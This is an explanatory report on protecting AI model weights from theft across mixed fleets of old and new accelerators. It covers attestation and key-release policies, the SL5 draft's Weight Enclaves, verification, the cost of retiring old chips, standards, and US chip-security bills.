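Suppose a developer puts a copy of its weights on every server in a fleet of 1,000 new servers and 50 old ones. Each new server has a 0.01% chance of having its copy stolen in a year, and each old one has a 1% chance. These numbers are invented, since operators don't publish real ones. Suppose also that the thefts are independent, so a theft from one server doesn't change the chance of a theft from another.

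If *n* servers each have a yearly chance *p* of a theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the new servers, that is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%. For the old ones, it is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. The chance of at least one theft across the fleet is about 45%, slightly less than the sum of the two, because thieves could succeed against both old and new servers in the same year.

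The old servers make up less than 5% of the fleet but are four times as likely to lose a copy as all the new ones together. The table shows what happens if the developer changes the number of servers that hold the weights.

| Servers holding a copy | Share that are new | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new and 50 old | 95% | 45% |
| 2,000 new and 50 old | 98% | 50% |
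| 1,000 new and 25 old | 98% | 30% |
| 1,000 new | 100% | 10% |
| 100 new | 100% | 1% |

Buying another 1,000 new servers raises the protected share from 95% to 98% but makes theft more likely, because the old servers still hold copies of the weights and the new servers add more. Removing the weights from half of the old servers also raises the share to 98%, with a much lower risk. A developer would learn more from counting the copies on each kind of server than from the protected share.

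### When one flaw exposes a whole generation

Break-ins are not independent, because servers of the same generation share circuits, firmware and often software. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each year of finding and using a flaw that opens every new server. A developer with copies on 100 new servers and no old ones then has a 3% chance of a theft instead of 1%. Keeping fewer copies would barely help, because the flaw works as well against one server as against 100.

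Assuming independence can also exaggerate the risk. If all 50 old servers had the same weakness, and attackers either found it that year or didn't, a 1% chance for each server would mean a 1% chance for the whole group instead of 40%. A shared flaw is dangerous because an operator may leave it out of the estimate. Studying past break-ins can't establish a figure like 0.01% per server if the largest risk is a flaw that nobody has discovered yet.

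Using several kinds of chip can make theft of a model's weights more likely, but it helps keep the service running. A thief needs only one copy of the weights. If a developer keeps copies on two generations of chip, and each generation has an independent 2% chance of a flaw shared by all its chips, the chance that at least one exposes the weights is about 4%. When a flaw is found in one generation, the operator can withdraw its keys and move the work to the other.

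Diversity protects secrecy only if a thief has to defeat both kinds of device to reach the same copy. If the two barriers are independent, the 2% chances multiply to 0.04%, or one in 2,500. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires this arrangement for links between sites, with two encryption devices from different suppliers placed one after the other. Apple's use of two independent roots of trust at Google follows similar reasoning.

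Two generations of GPU may also be less diverse than they look. TEE.fail showed that an H100 server and a B200 server can both depend on host processors vulnerable to the same attack.

### Where old and new chips meet

A job that runs on both old and new servers is only as safe as the old ones. If the operator splits a model's layers between a B300 server and an A100 server, an intruder on the A100 server can read part of the model. Training can expose more, because developers often give each group of servers a complete copy of the model and a different share of the data. An intruder with access to a group of A100 servers could then read the whole model.

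Nvidia's reference design for confidential containers rules out such a mixture inside a single server but allows confidential and ordinary servers in the same cluster. The operator then has to configure the cluster to prevent a sensitive job from running on both kinds of server.

Encrypting a link requires a capable device at both ends. A B300 server can encrypt what it sends over the network to an A100 server, but the A100's host has to decrypt the data in ordinary memory before passing it on. Some systems send data unencrypted when the device at the other end doesn't support encryption. An attacker could exploit this with a downgrade attack, making a new server appear to be an old one. The SL5 draft would prevent this by requiring accelerators to authenticate each other, without relying on their hosts, before they exchange data.

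The verifier also becomes more complicated. Nvidia's *Attestation Examples* has separate procedures for Hopper and Blackwell, each with a single-GPU and a multi-GPU version. The host processor can be from Intel or AMD, which gives up to eight combinations. Intel says that on an Intel server, one service checks the processor and another, run by Nvidia, checks the GPU. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the GPU result includes the driver and firmware versions and whether the GPU's measurements match the reference values. The operator still has to decide which versions to accept.

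A verifier can't use a single minimum firmware version for all chips, even within one generation. In its August 2025 release notes, Nvidia requires firmware 96.00.D9 for the H100 and H200 but 96.00.D0 for the weaker H20, though all three are Hopper GPUs. A verifier that applied the H20's minimum to every Hopper GPU would accept H100s with outdated firmware.

An attacker can also make old firmware pass for new. WhatsApp's system relied on the patch level that an AMD processor's own firmware reported, so an attacker who had compromised an old version could have reported a newer one. Meta now checks the patch level against a certificate signed by AMD, which an attacker can't forge by compromising the firmware.

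If a sudden rise in demand fills the protected servers, or if they fail, the operator may want to relax these rules and send requests to unprotected ones. An unprotected reserve server that has to take over within seconds needs the weights in advance, so it exposes a copy all year even if it answers requests for only a few hours. Nvidia notes that confidential computing doesn't guarantee availability and recommends running replicas. Those replicas also need to be on protected servers to keep the weights protected.

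The key service has nothing to check on servers whose chips cannot attest at all, such as the A100. The operator could release the key to them on other grounds, such as the server's network address or an engineer's approval. An intruder could then imitate an A100 server to get the key without passing attestation. If the new servers use the same key, this exception undermines their attestation.

### Separate pools and a key-release policy

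The main remedy is to divide the fleet into pools and release each model's key only to chips that meet a stated policy. Standard software can already sort the servers. Nvidia's *Early Access* guide describes a program that detects servers that have a Hopper GPU and an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, labels them as capable of confidential computing, and installs the confidential software only on them.

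The labels help the cluster manager send work to the right servers, but they don't prove that a server is protected. An intruder who controls the cluster manager could put a false label on an unprotected server. The key service therefore has to ignore labels and rely on attestation.

For a developer with A100, H200 and B300 servers, a policy could read as follows:

1. This policy covers the weights of our newest model and everything we derive from them, including compressed and fine-tuned versions.
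2. The key service may release the key to H200 servers in Protected PCIe mode and to B300 servers in multi-GPU confidential mode. It never releases the key to A100 servers.
3. The host processor and every GPU must pass attestation together. If one GPU fails, the server gets no key.
4. Each chip model has its own minimum firmware version. For the host processor, the key service checks the version against the maker's signed certificate.
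5. The host processor must be on our register of machines in guarded buildings.
6. The server must run software that we have approved, with no remote login.
7. Each attestation report must contain a random number that the key service has just issued.
8. Every server must restart and attest again within seven days, or immediately if we withdraw approval for its firmware.
9. If no approved server is free, requests wait or go to a less valuable model. Nobody may make an exception at busy times.
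10. Two people must approve any change to this policy.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report. WhatsApp's reports originally lacked one, so someone who broke into a single server could have kept its report and keys and used them to run a fake server indefinitely. The register limits the damage from attestation keys that thieves extract from processors elsewhere. Trail of Bits found that Meta, too, needed tighter control over which processors its system would trust.

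Regular restarts are necessary because the key service can't take a key back. A server that received the key on Monday can still use it on Tuesday, even if the developer has since learned that the server's firmware is flawed. The seven-day interval between restarts is arbitrary, and a shorter one means more interruptions.

Real systems already enforce some of these rules. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that each virtual machine contains a fixed list of acceptable versions for the GPU's firmware and the NVLink switches. If a check fails, the virtual machine shuts down. In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware and disabled security features.

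The key service can be split in two. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft by Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), describes a prototype for an encrypted AI model in which one service checks the attestation result and then requests the key from a second service, which applies its own policy. An intruder who loosens the first service's policy still has to satisfy the second's.

The developer can test the policy by trying to break it. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists several attempts that must fail, including one with altered software and one with a GPU that isn't in confidential mode. An operator with a mixed fleet should also request the key from an A100 server and from an H200 with firmware one version too old. Trail of Bits thinks this kind of testing would have caught many of the problems in WhatsApp's service.

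A developer can also write a stricter policy that allows its most valuable models only on B300 servers, because Hopper's Protected PCIe mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. Meta accepted that weakness for some models on H100s. It argued that NVLink's high speed and the lack of commercial equipment for intercepting it reduce the risk, and said it was still evaluating hardware with encrypted links, such as Blackwell. Accepting the risk may be reasonable for a service that summarises messages, but a state trying to steal frontier weights could build its own interception equipment.

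### Weight Enclaves

The SL5 draft describes a much stricter kind of pool, the *Weight Enclave*, meant mainly for models that can automate AI research. The draft's goal is for developers to have the option of SL5 security by 2028 or 2029.

An enclave contains only the machines that need direct access to the weights to train, run or fine-tune the model or study how it works. It sits inside a larger private network with no outside connections. Researchers can try out new code in the larger network, but only tested and signed code may run in the enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively.

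Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Hardware caps how much data can leave an enclave. Anything above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a disk that staff carry out under guard. The cap is the last defence, and it doesn't depend on the age of the accelerators.

The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the model's useful output. To keep the output below the limit, the draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or summarising results before they leave. Training one model across several sites would be difficult, but the draft mentions a speculative solution in which the sites work separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media.

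The accelerators must have a root of trust, attestation, encrypted links and protection against physical tampering. They must also block the host from their memory, using rules they control themselves. According to the draft, Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation depends on the host processor's TEE, and because commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. So even a fleet of only Blackwell servers would not qualify. The draft lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question.

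Before accepting a delivery, the operator would test a sample of the accelerators to check that the host can't read their memory, that their attestation reports are valid and that they refuse unsigned firmware. This would give the operator some evidence of its own, beyond the chipmaker's description.

### What separation costs and leaves uncovered

Separate pools need more servers because they can't share spare capacity freely. Suppose a protected model needs 600 servers by day and 300 at night, while less sensitive work needs 300 by day and 600 at night. A shared fleet of 900 servers could do both. Two separate pools would need 600 each, or 1,200 in total, and a quarter of the servers would always be idle.

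The operator can avoid this cost by letting less sensitive work use idle protected servers but never running the protected model on ordinary ones. In this example, 600 protected servers and 300 ordinary ones would be enough. But the borrowed servers have to restart between uses, or run the less sensitive work in confidential mode, which slows it somewhat. The operator also needs to buy more protected servers than ordinary ones. A Weight Enclave rules out most borrowing because only authorised software may run there.

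A separate pool of servers can sit mostly unused, as Apple's Private Cloud Compute reportedly did. In March 2026, MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* relayed a report that Apple was using only about 10% of the system's capacity on average, and that some of the servers were still in warehouses. The reported reason was low demand, not the separation itself. Still, a company that builds a separate pool has to guess how large to make it, and can't easily use the surplus for other work.

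A separate pool protects only the copies of a model's weights that stay inside it. If a developer trains the model on ordinary servers and encrypts the weights afterwards, an intruder may already have copied them during training. Researchers may also keep earlier versions of the model elsewhere, and these can be almost as valuable as the final one. The pool also does not stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the approved software or gains control of the encryption key service.

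An air-gapped enclave also can't serve the public, so a developer that wants to sell access to its best model has to run it somewhere with outside connections, under weaker rules.

### Who can verify what

The operator, its customers and an outside inspector have access to different evidence. In the table, the customer is a developer that rents servers and holds the key to its own weights.

| Claim | Operator | Customer | Outside inspector |
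|---|---|---|---|
| This server has a genuine chip with protection switched on | Can check by attestation | Can check before releasing the key | Can check if the operator allows it |
| Every listed server meets the policy | Can check by attestation and from its records | Can check only servers that request its key | Can check all of them or a random sample |
| The building keeps intruders away from the servers | Can check directly | Usually relies on the contract or an audit | Can check by visiting |
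| The list includes every server | Can check purchase records and search the site | Cannot check | Can check partly, with access to sites and records |
| No unlisted machine holds a copy | Can't be certain | Can't be certain | Can't establish by attestation |

An operator knows which servers it bought, where it put them and how it configured them. Its records can still be wrong, and they don't include what a dishonest employee has hidden.

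A customer can check a server without trusting the operator's records, but still depends on the cloud company for physical security, as the research survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. On an eight-GPU server, the customer also can't check the NVLink routing.

Some companies publish extra evidence. Before sending messages to a server, WhatsApp compares the server's measurements with a log kept by another company, currently Cloudflare, so Meta can't quietly give one user different software from everyone else. Apple keeps a record of all the Google hardware that belongs to Private Cloud Compute. It can add entries but can't secretly change or delete them, and it also publishes the software for inspection. Outsiders can check that a server is on the list, which is more than most customers can check about the servers they use.

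Published software is most useful if outsiders can rebuild it from its source code and get the same measurement. Otherwise, they have to take the company's word that the code they read is the code that runs. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress toward reproducible builds but had not fully achieved them.

An inspector who visits 60 randomly chosen servers in the example fleet of 1,050 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50 old ones. If only one server were unprotected, the chance of finding it would be about 6%. Sampling can therefore detect widespread neglect but will probably miss a single hidden copy. Remote attestation makes it practical to check every listed server that can attest.

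Large training runs are harder to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that TEEs are better suited to limited checks on single GPUs than to attesting a whole frontier training run. One reason it gives is that TEEs lack support for multiple GPUs, but Nvidia had already added that support within a server. The conclusion still holds for the largest models, because a run on thousands of GPUs spans many separately protected servers.

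Inspectors also lack an agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. In July, speakers at a NIST (2026) workshop on AI data center security presented the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards.

The hardest claim to verify is that no unlisted machine holds a copy of the weights. Attestation provides evidence only about machines that respond, and a thief's machine won't respond. Finding every accelerator wouldn't be enough either, because a terabyte of weights fits on a single disk. A search can find a stolen copy, but finding none is only weak evidence that none exists.

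An inspector could get stronger evidence by examining how the weights could have left since the developer created them. Suppose a developer trains a model entirely inside an enclave whose output never exceeds 400 kilobytes per hour, the limit in RAND's example. At most 3.5 gigabytes could leave over the network in a year, or 0.35% of a terabyte of weights. The inspector would still have to check that the limiter works, that there is no other connection and that nobody has carried out a disk. The SL5 draft helps with the last check by requiring two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is near the machines.

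This evidence has to start with training. If a developer trains a model on an ordinary cluster and later moves the weights into an enclave, an inspector can't rule out that someone copied them before the move.

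## What buyers and operators can do about the delay

A developer that wants to train a model entirely inside an enclave needs suitable accelerators before training begins. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore concentrates on what buyers have to arrange years ahead, such as buildings, staff and hardware. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that published the draft standard in March 2026, wants developers to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Developers should be able to reach that level of security within six months of deciding to, but they would not have to operate at it all the time.

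Six months is long enough to change settings and move work between servers, but not to design a chip, so the plan works only if developers already own or rent accelerators with the right circuits when they make the decision.

### What the draft tells buyers to demand

The draft asks buyers to write six features into their contracts for accelerators:

- **A root of trust** with an identity key that the maker embeds during manufacture, and key storage that the host can't access.
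- **Attestation** that a remote party can check without trusting the host.
- **Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator**, which the host can't override even with an administrator's privileges.
- **Link encryption** for all data that passes between accelerators.
- **Code checks**, so that the accelerator refuses any firmware or model code without a valid signature.
- **Tamper protection** for every part of the chip that handles unencrypted data, including the computing cores and the memory. A chip that detects tampering might erase its secrets.

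Buyers have to tell the chipmaker their security requirements while it is still planning the chip. The contract should also let them test a sample before accepting the delivery.

Signed code alone doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who controls the host may be able to combine permitted operations in a harmful way. For example, an operation that copies a block of memory and one that returns results to the host are harmless separately, but together they could leak the weights. The draft suggests that the accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Huawei's Ascend-CC design. It also suggests that the developer could merge many operations into a few large programs and verify that no combination of these can leak data. This second remedy doesn't need the chipmaker's help, so developers could try it on accelerators they already have.

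### Whether Rubin closes Blackwell's gaps

According to the draft, Blackwell's two gaps are that it depends on the host processor's TEE and that its threat model excludes physical attacks.

Rubin probably narrows the first gap but doesn't close it. A Vera Rubin rack no longer depends on Intel's or AMD's technology, but its rack-wide TEE still appears to rely on the Vera host processor. The draft calls for an accelerator that can protect its memory even if the host processor's TEE fails. The smaller Rubin servers still use Intel or AMD processors, so they are closer to Blackwell.

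There is less reason to think Rubin closes the second gap. Encrypting every bus in the rack would stop someone from reading the weights with a probe on the wiring. But the draft also requires protection for the cores, which have to work on unencrypted data, and Nvidia has not publicly described any such protection in Rubin. A buyer who needs SL5 should treat both gaps as open until Nvidia publishes a threat model for Rubin that includes physical attacks.

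### What is still possible by 2029

Petrie and Aarne estimate that new circuits take one to four years, so a chipmaker that started at the end of 2026 would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. A major change to the architecture takes about three years, so it would be ready at the end of 2029, just as the draft's target period ends. Chips that go on sale in 2028 are probably too far along for large changes, though a chipmaker might still be able to make small ones.

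A developer doesn't need to convert its whole fleet by then. It could build an enclave for one or two models from the first few months' production of a new chip, long before that chip makes up most of the fleet. Some features may not need a new chip. A chipmaker might be able to use firmware to give the accelerator more control over its own memory, and a tamper-detecting enclosure around the server could provide some of the protection the chip lacks.

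By 2029, a developer could plausibly have a secure building, vetted staff, strict limits on outgoing data, and racks with encrypted links and attestation. It is much less likely to have accelerators with all six features, unless chipmakers began work on them before the draft appeared.

Even 2029 might be too late for the draft's main purpose, protecting a developer that is close to automating AI research. The draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Developers therefore also need measures that work with the chips they already have.

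### Four responses compared

The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Response | Main cost | How soon it helps | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying for security ahead of need | Higher prices, more testing and less choice of hardware | From the next delivery for existing features; after several years for new circuits | Weights on the new servers |
| Moving old chips to less sensitive work | Less flexibility, and possibly more new chips | Days to weeks | Weights that no longer have to be on old chips |
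| Retiring old chips early | Lost output, less running costs and resale value | Weeks to months, or longer if the operator needs replacements first | The same weights as moving the chips to other work |
| Relying on buildings, staff and limits on outgoing data | Modest for a limit on one cluster; tens of billions of dollars for full SL5 sites | Months for a limit; years for a building | Weights on chips of any age, but mainly against physical theft and bulk copying |

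### Buying for security ahead of need

Much of the benefit comes from avoiding mistakes that are cheap to prevent. An operator that buys GPUs with a confidential mode should also buy host processors that support it and PCIe switches that can pass encrypted traffic. It might also pay slightly more for a server whose management controller is on a replaceable module. If all this added 2% to the price of 100,000 accelerators at $25,000 each, it would cost $50 million, for hardware the operator may use until 2031 or later.

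A purchase contract should require a protection that already works, because a new chip may only support it later, as happened with the B200. The buyer could withhold part of the payment until the protection passes a test on the exact server, driver and number of GPUs the buyer plans to use. The contract could also require security fixes and attestation reference values for as long as the buyer expects to keep the hardware.

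Developers that rent most of their accelerators, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, need similar terms in their leases. They could ask for confidential mode, the right to attest each server, and the right to exchange old servers for newer ones before the lease ends. A cloud company will probably charge for the right to exchange servers, because it would have to find another customer for the old ones.

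Operators who buy early risk paying for a security feature that turns out to have a flaw or that they never switch on. But a confidential mode that is off doesn't slow the chip, so an unused feature costs only its share of the purchase price.

### Moving old chips to less sensitive work

Operators can keep valuable model weights, and the keys that decrypt them, off servers with older chips such as the A100, so that those servers can't leak them. Models whose weights anyone can download are the safest to run there, because there are no secret weights to steal. Old chips can also run recommendation systems, prepare training data with public models, or serve a developer's older and less capable models.

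Moving old chips to harmless work is usually the cheapest and fastest response if the operator has enough of that work. If the fleet keeps growing at its current rate, old chips will provide only 5% of its computing power three years after a new protection arrives, so finding harmless work for them should be simple. If the fleet doesn't grow, they will still provide 40%, and the developer may need them to serve its best model.

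The operator also has to separate the old servers from the new ones. Otherwise, an intruder who breaks into an old server might use its network access or stored passwords to attack the machines that do hold the weights.

### What early retirement really costs

Suppose an operator bought 100,000 accelerators at $25,000 each, or $2.5 billion in total, and is considering retiring them after three years. At that point, $1.25 billion of the cost would still be on its books if it depreciates them evenly over six years, or $1 billion if it does so over five.

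The chips are identical in both cases, so the difference of $250 million comes entirely from an accounting choice. Neither figure is what the operator loses by retiring them, because it has already spent the money. By retiring them, it gives up the income they would still have earned, but it no longer has to pay for their electricity, cooling and upkeep, and it can sell them. Ignoring interest, the cost per chip is:

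cost = years left × (yearly income − yearly running cost) − resale value

Suppose that each chip would earn $10,000 a year for three more years, cost $5,000 a year to run, and sell for $6,000. That income is somewhat less than an A100 would have earned if rented around the clock at its December 2025 price of $1.35 an hour. Retiring the chip would lose the operator $9,000, which is the $15,000 it would have earned after running costs minus the $6,000 from the sale. The loss for all 100,000 chips would be $900 million. If running costs were $8,000 a year, the operator would lose nothing by retiring the chips, although the same $1 billion or $1.25 billion would still be on its books.

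Where electricity is scarce, the cost of running an older chip should include the profit that a newer chip could make with the same power. But to earn that profit, the operator has to buy newer chips sooner than planned, and they may not be available.

The book value still influences the decision, because writing it off reduces the company's reported profit that year. A manager whose bonus depends on that profit might keep the chips even if selling them would be better for the company. An operator that expects to replace hardware early for security reasons could reduce this problem by depreciating the chips over a shorter period from the start.

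Retiring old chips is rarely better than moving them to other work if the only goal is to keep model weights secret. Either option removes the weights from the old servers, but chips that run public models still earn money. Retirement makes more sense if the operator has no suitable work for the old servers, can't separate them from the new ones, or needs their space and power for protected chips.

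### Buildings, staff and limits on outgoing data

Some defences work with accelerators of any age. The SL5 draft borrows many of them from the rooms where the US government handles its most secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling completely enclose the space, normally without windows. People enter through a small space between two locked doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind them. Wireless devices are forbidden. Anyone without the highest of five internal clearance levels needs a constant escort.

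Metal shielding prevents attackers outside it from reading the electrical and radio signals that computers give off. For racks in a Weight Enclave, the draft requires shielding that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

Guards, enclosures and hardware limits on outgoing data can make up for some of the security features an A100 lacks. Guards and enclosures make it harder to reach the chip's memory or tap its links, but they don't stop someone who takes over the host through software and reads the weights. A hardware limit on outgoing data can prevent that intruder from sending the weights out over the network, but not from altering the model or using it inside the data center.

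The limit is also hard to apply to a popular public service. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 4 megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief could send out a terabyte of weights in less than three days. Hiding the weights in 1% of the traffic would stretch the theft to about nine months, so the operator would have to monitor the traffic as well as limit its volume. Guo and Tomlinson mention rate limits on incoming and outgoing gateways as an option for some high-security data centers.

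Staff are another weak point. The draft would have companies check employees with the most sensitive access every 13 months, and everyone else at least every 18 months. But it acknowledges that private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as governments can, and leaves open whether SL5 is possible without government help.

Guards don't help against a server that arrives with a hidden backdoor. IAPS considers supply chain tampering a neglected danger and recommends moving production of key components out of China. The draft calls for buyers to inspect critical hardware before use, for example with X-rays.

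IFP published a proposal for the US government to build full SL5 sites with private companies, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The project would begin with small pilot sites that can run models but not train large new ones. Developers could also use a pilot site as emergency protection for a model whose importance they recognise only after training.

### What large buyers have asked for

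In *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, OpenAI called for GPUs that can prove their identity and keep model weights encrypted until the weights reach the chip. It also wanted developers to be able to encrypt weights for a particular GPU or group of GPUs.

Nvidia has since delivered parts of what OpenAI requested, including confidential computing on eight GPUs, but the dates suggest the request was not the cause. Hopper's circuits date from 2022, and Nvidia had presented Blackwell two months before OpenAI's post. The Rubin chips were at the factory by August 2025, 15 months after the post. If a major change takes about three years, Nvidia had probably settled most of Rubin's security design before OpenAI asked. The request may have influenced software, or chips that are not yet on sale.

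In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it was designing its own accelerators with Broadcom. It can set the requirements for those chips itself, as Google does for TPUs.

Buyers would have more influence if they asked together. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a shared list of requirements from a few of them would be hard for a chipmaker to ignore. The SL5 draft could become that list. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it, although the draft notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

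### Standards

NIST's drafts don't yet require anyone to buy a particular feature. The July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which was open for comments until September 25, recommends hardware roots of trust and confidential computing in general terms, and companies can choose whether to follow it. It covers the computing environment, while a separate project covers buildings, staff and the supply chain. The draft by Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll describes a key-release prototype that buyers could copy.

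A voluntary standard can become a requirement when buyers, investors or insurers ask for it. IAPS argues that governments could use a data center standard in their purchasing and export rules, and that companies could use it to demonstrate their security to investors, insurers and customers. The SL5 draft would be fairly easy to use in these ways because it is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures that many organisations already use.

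A standard for accelerators would have to treat chips already on sale differently from future designs. No buyer with a Blackwell fleet could comply if the standard required all six SL5 features immediately, but chipmakers would have no reason to improve security if it required only the features Blackwell has. The standard could set today's features as the minimum and announce stricter requirements three or four years ahead, so that chipmakers have time to design for them.

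### What US law would require

The main US bill on chip security, the Chip Security Act, deals with smuggling, not theft of model weights. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to Legis1.

In November 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) listed the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills that might be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act is probably one of them. Congress had not yet published the final text on December 4, so none of this was law.

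The best-known of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would limit who can buy the chips but would not change their circuits. The Senate has also passed a bill that would reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds.

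The Chip Security Act's main requirement would apply to some chips already sold, but only when someone exports them, re-exports them, or transfers them to or within a foreign country. This is the rule in the version the House committee approved in March, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). An A100 that stays in a data center in Virginia would be exempt. If its owner sold it to a buyer in Malaysia, the requirement would apply, provided the law covers the A100. The seller could comply without new circuits, because the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) accepts regular inspections or certificates from a US company that controls the chips.

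The committee's version also sets long deadlines. The basic requirement would take effect within a year of enactment, instead of the 180 days in the original bill. The Commerce Department would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, calls these periods far too long and urges the department to act sooner.

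None of the provisions that Rehman quotes requires memory isolation, link encryption or tamper protection. Location checks might encourage better roots of trust, but a developer could comply fully and still keep its best model on unprotected chips.

### Cost, vendor control and delay

Companies may object that they would pay for security that mostly benefits others, and IFP accepts that the incentives work this way. A developer bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and it falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its competitors don't. This is a good argument against relying on individual buyers, and it supports a common requirement, which would impose similar costs on all of them. The requirement could be limited to the accelerators that hold the most valuable weights. Nobody has published a price for tamper protection across a whole AI accelerator,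 so the cost of full SL5 hardware remains a guess.

A more difficult objection is that hardware security gives chipmakers more power over their customers. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Operators then can't fix flaws themselves and depend on the manufacturer's honesty and continued support. Nvidia has publicly opposed backdoors, kill switches and spyware in its chips. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill of that name, says the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch. This addresses the fear of government control, but operators would still depend on the manufacturer. They can reduce this dependence, though not remove it entirely, by keeping their own copies of the reference values, requiring signatures from two independent companies (as Apple does), and agreeing in advance on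 what happens if support ends.

Security requirements can also delay the chips themselves. If a late security feature postponed a new generation by a year, developers would lose a year of better performance and keep buying the older, less protected chips. So a buyer should normally ask for a new circuit in the next design that is still open to changes, and accept the current design without it. IFP makes a related argument for preparing SL5 tools without using them immediately, since having the option doesn't slow anyone down. The same argument applies to circuits that engineers include from the start of a design, which developers can leave switched off until they have a model that needs them.
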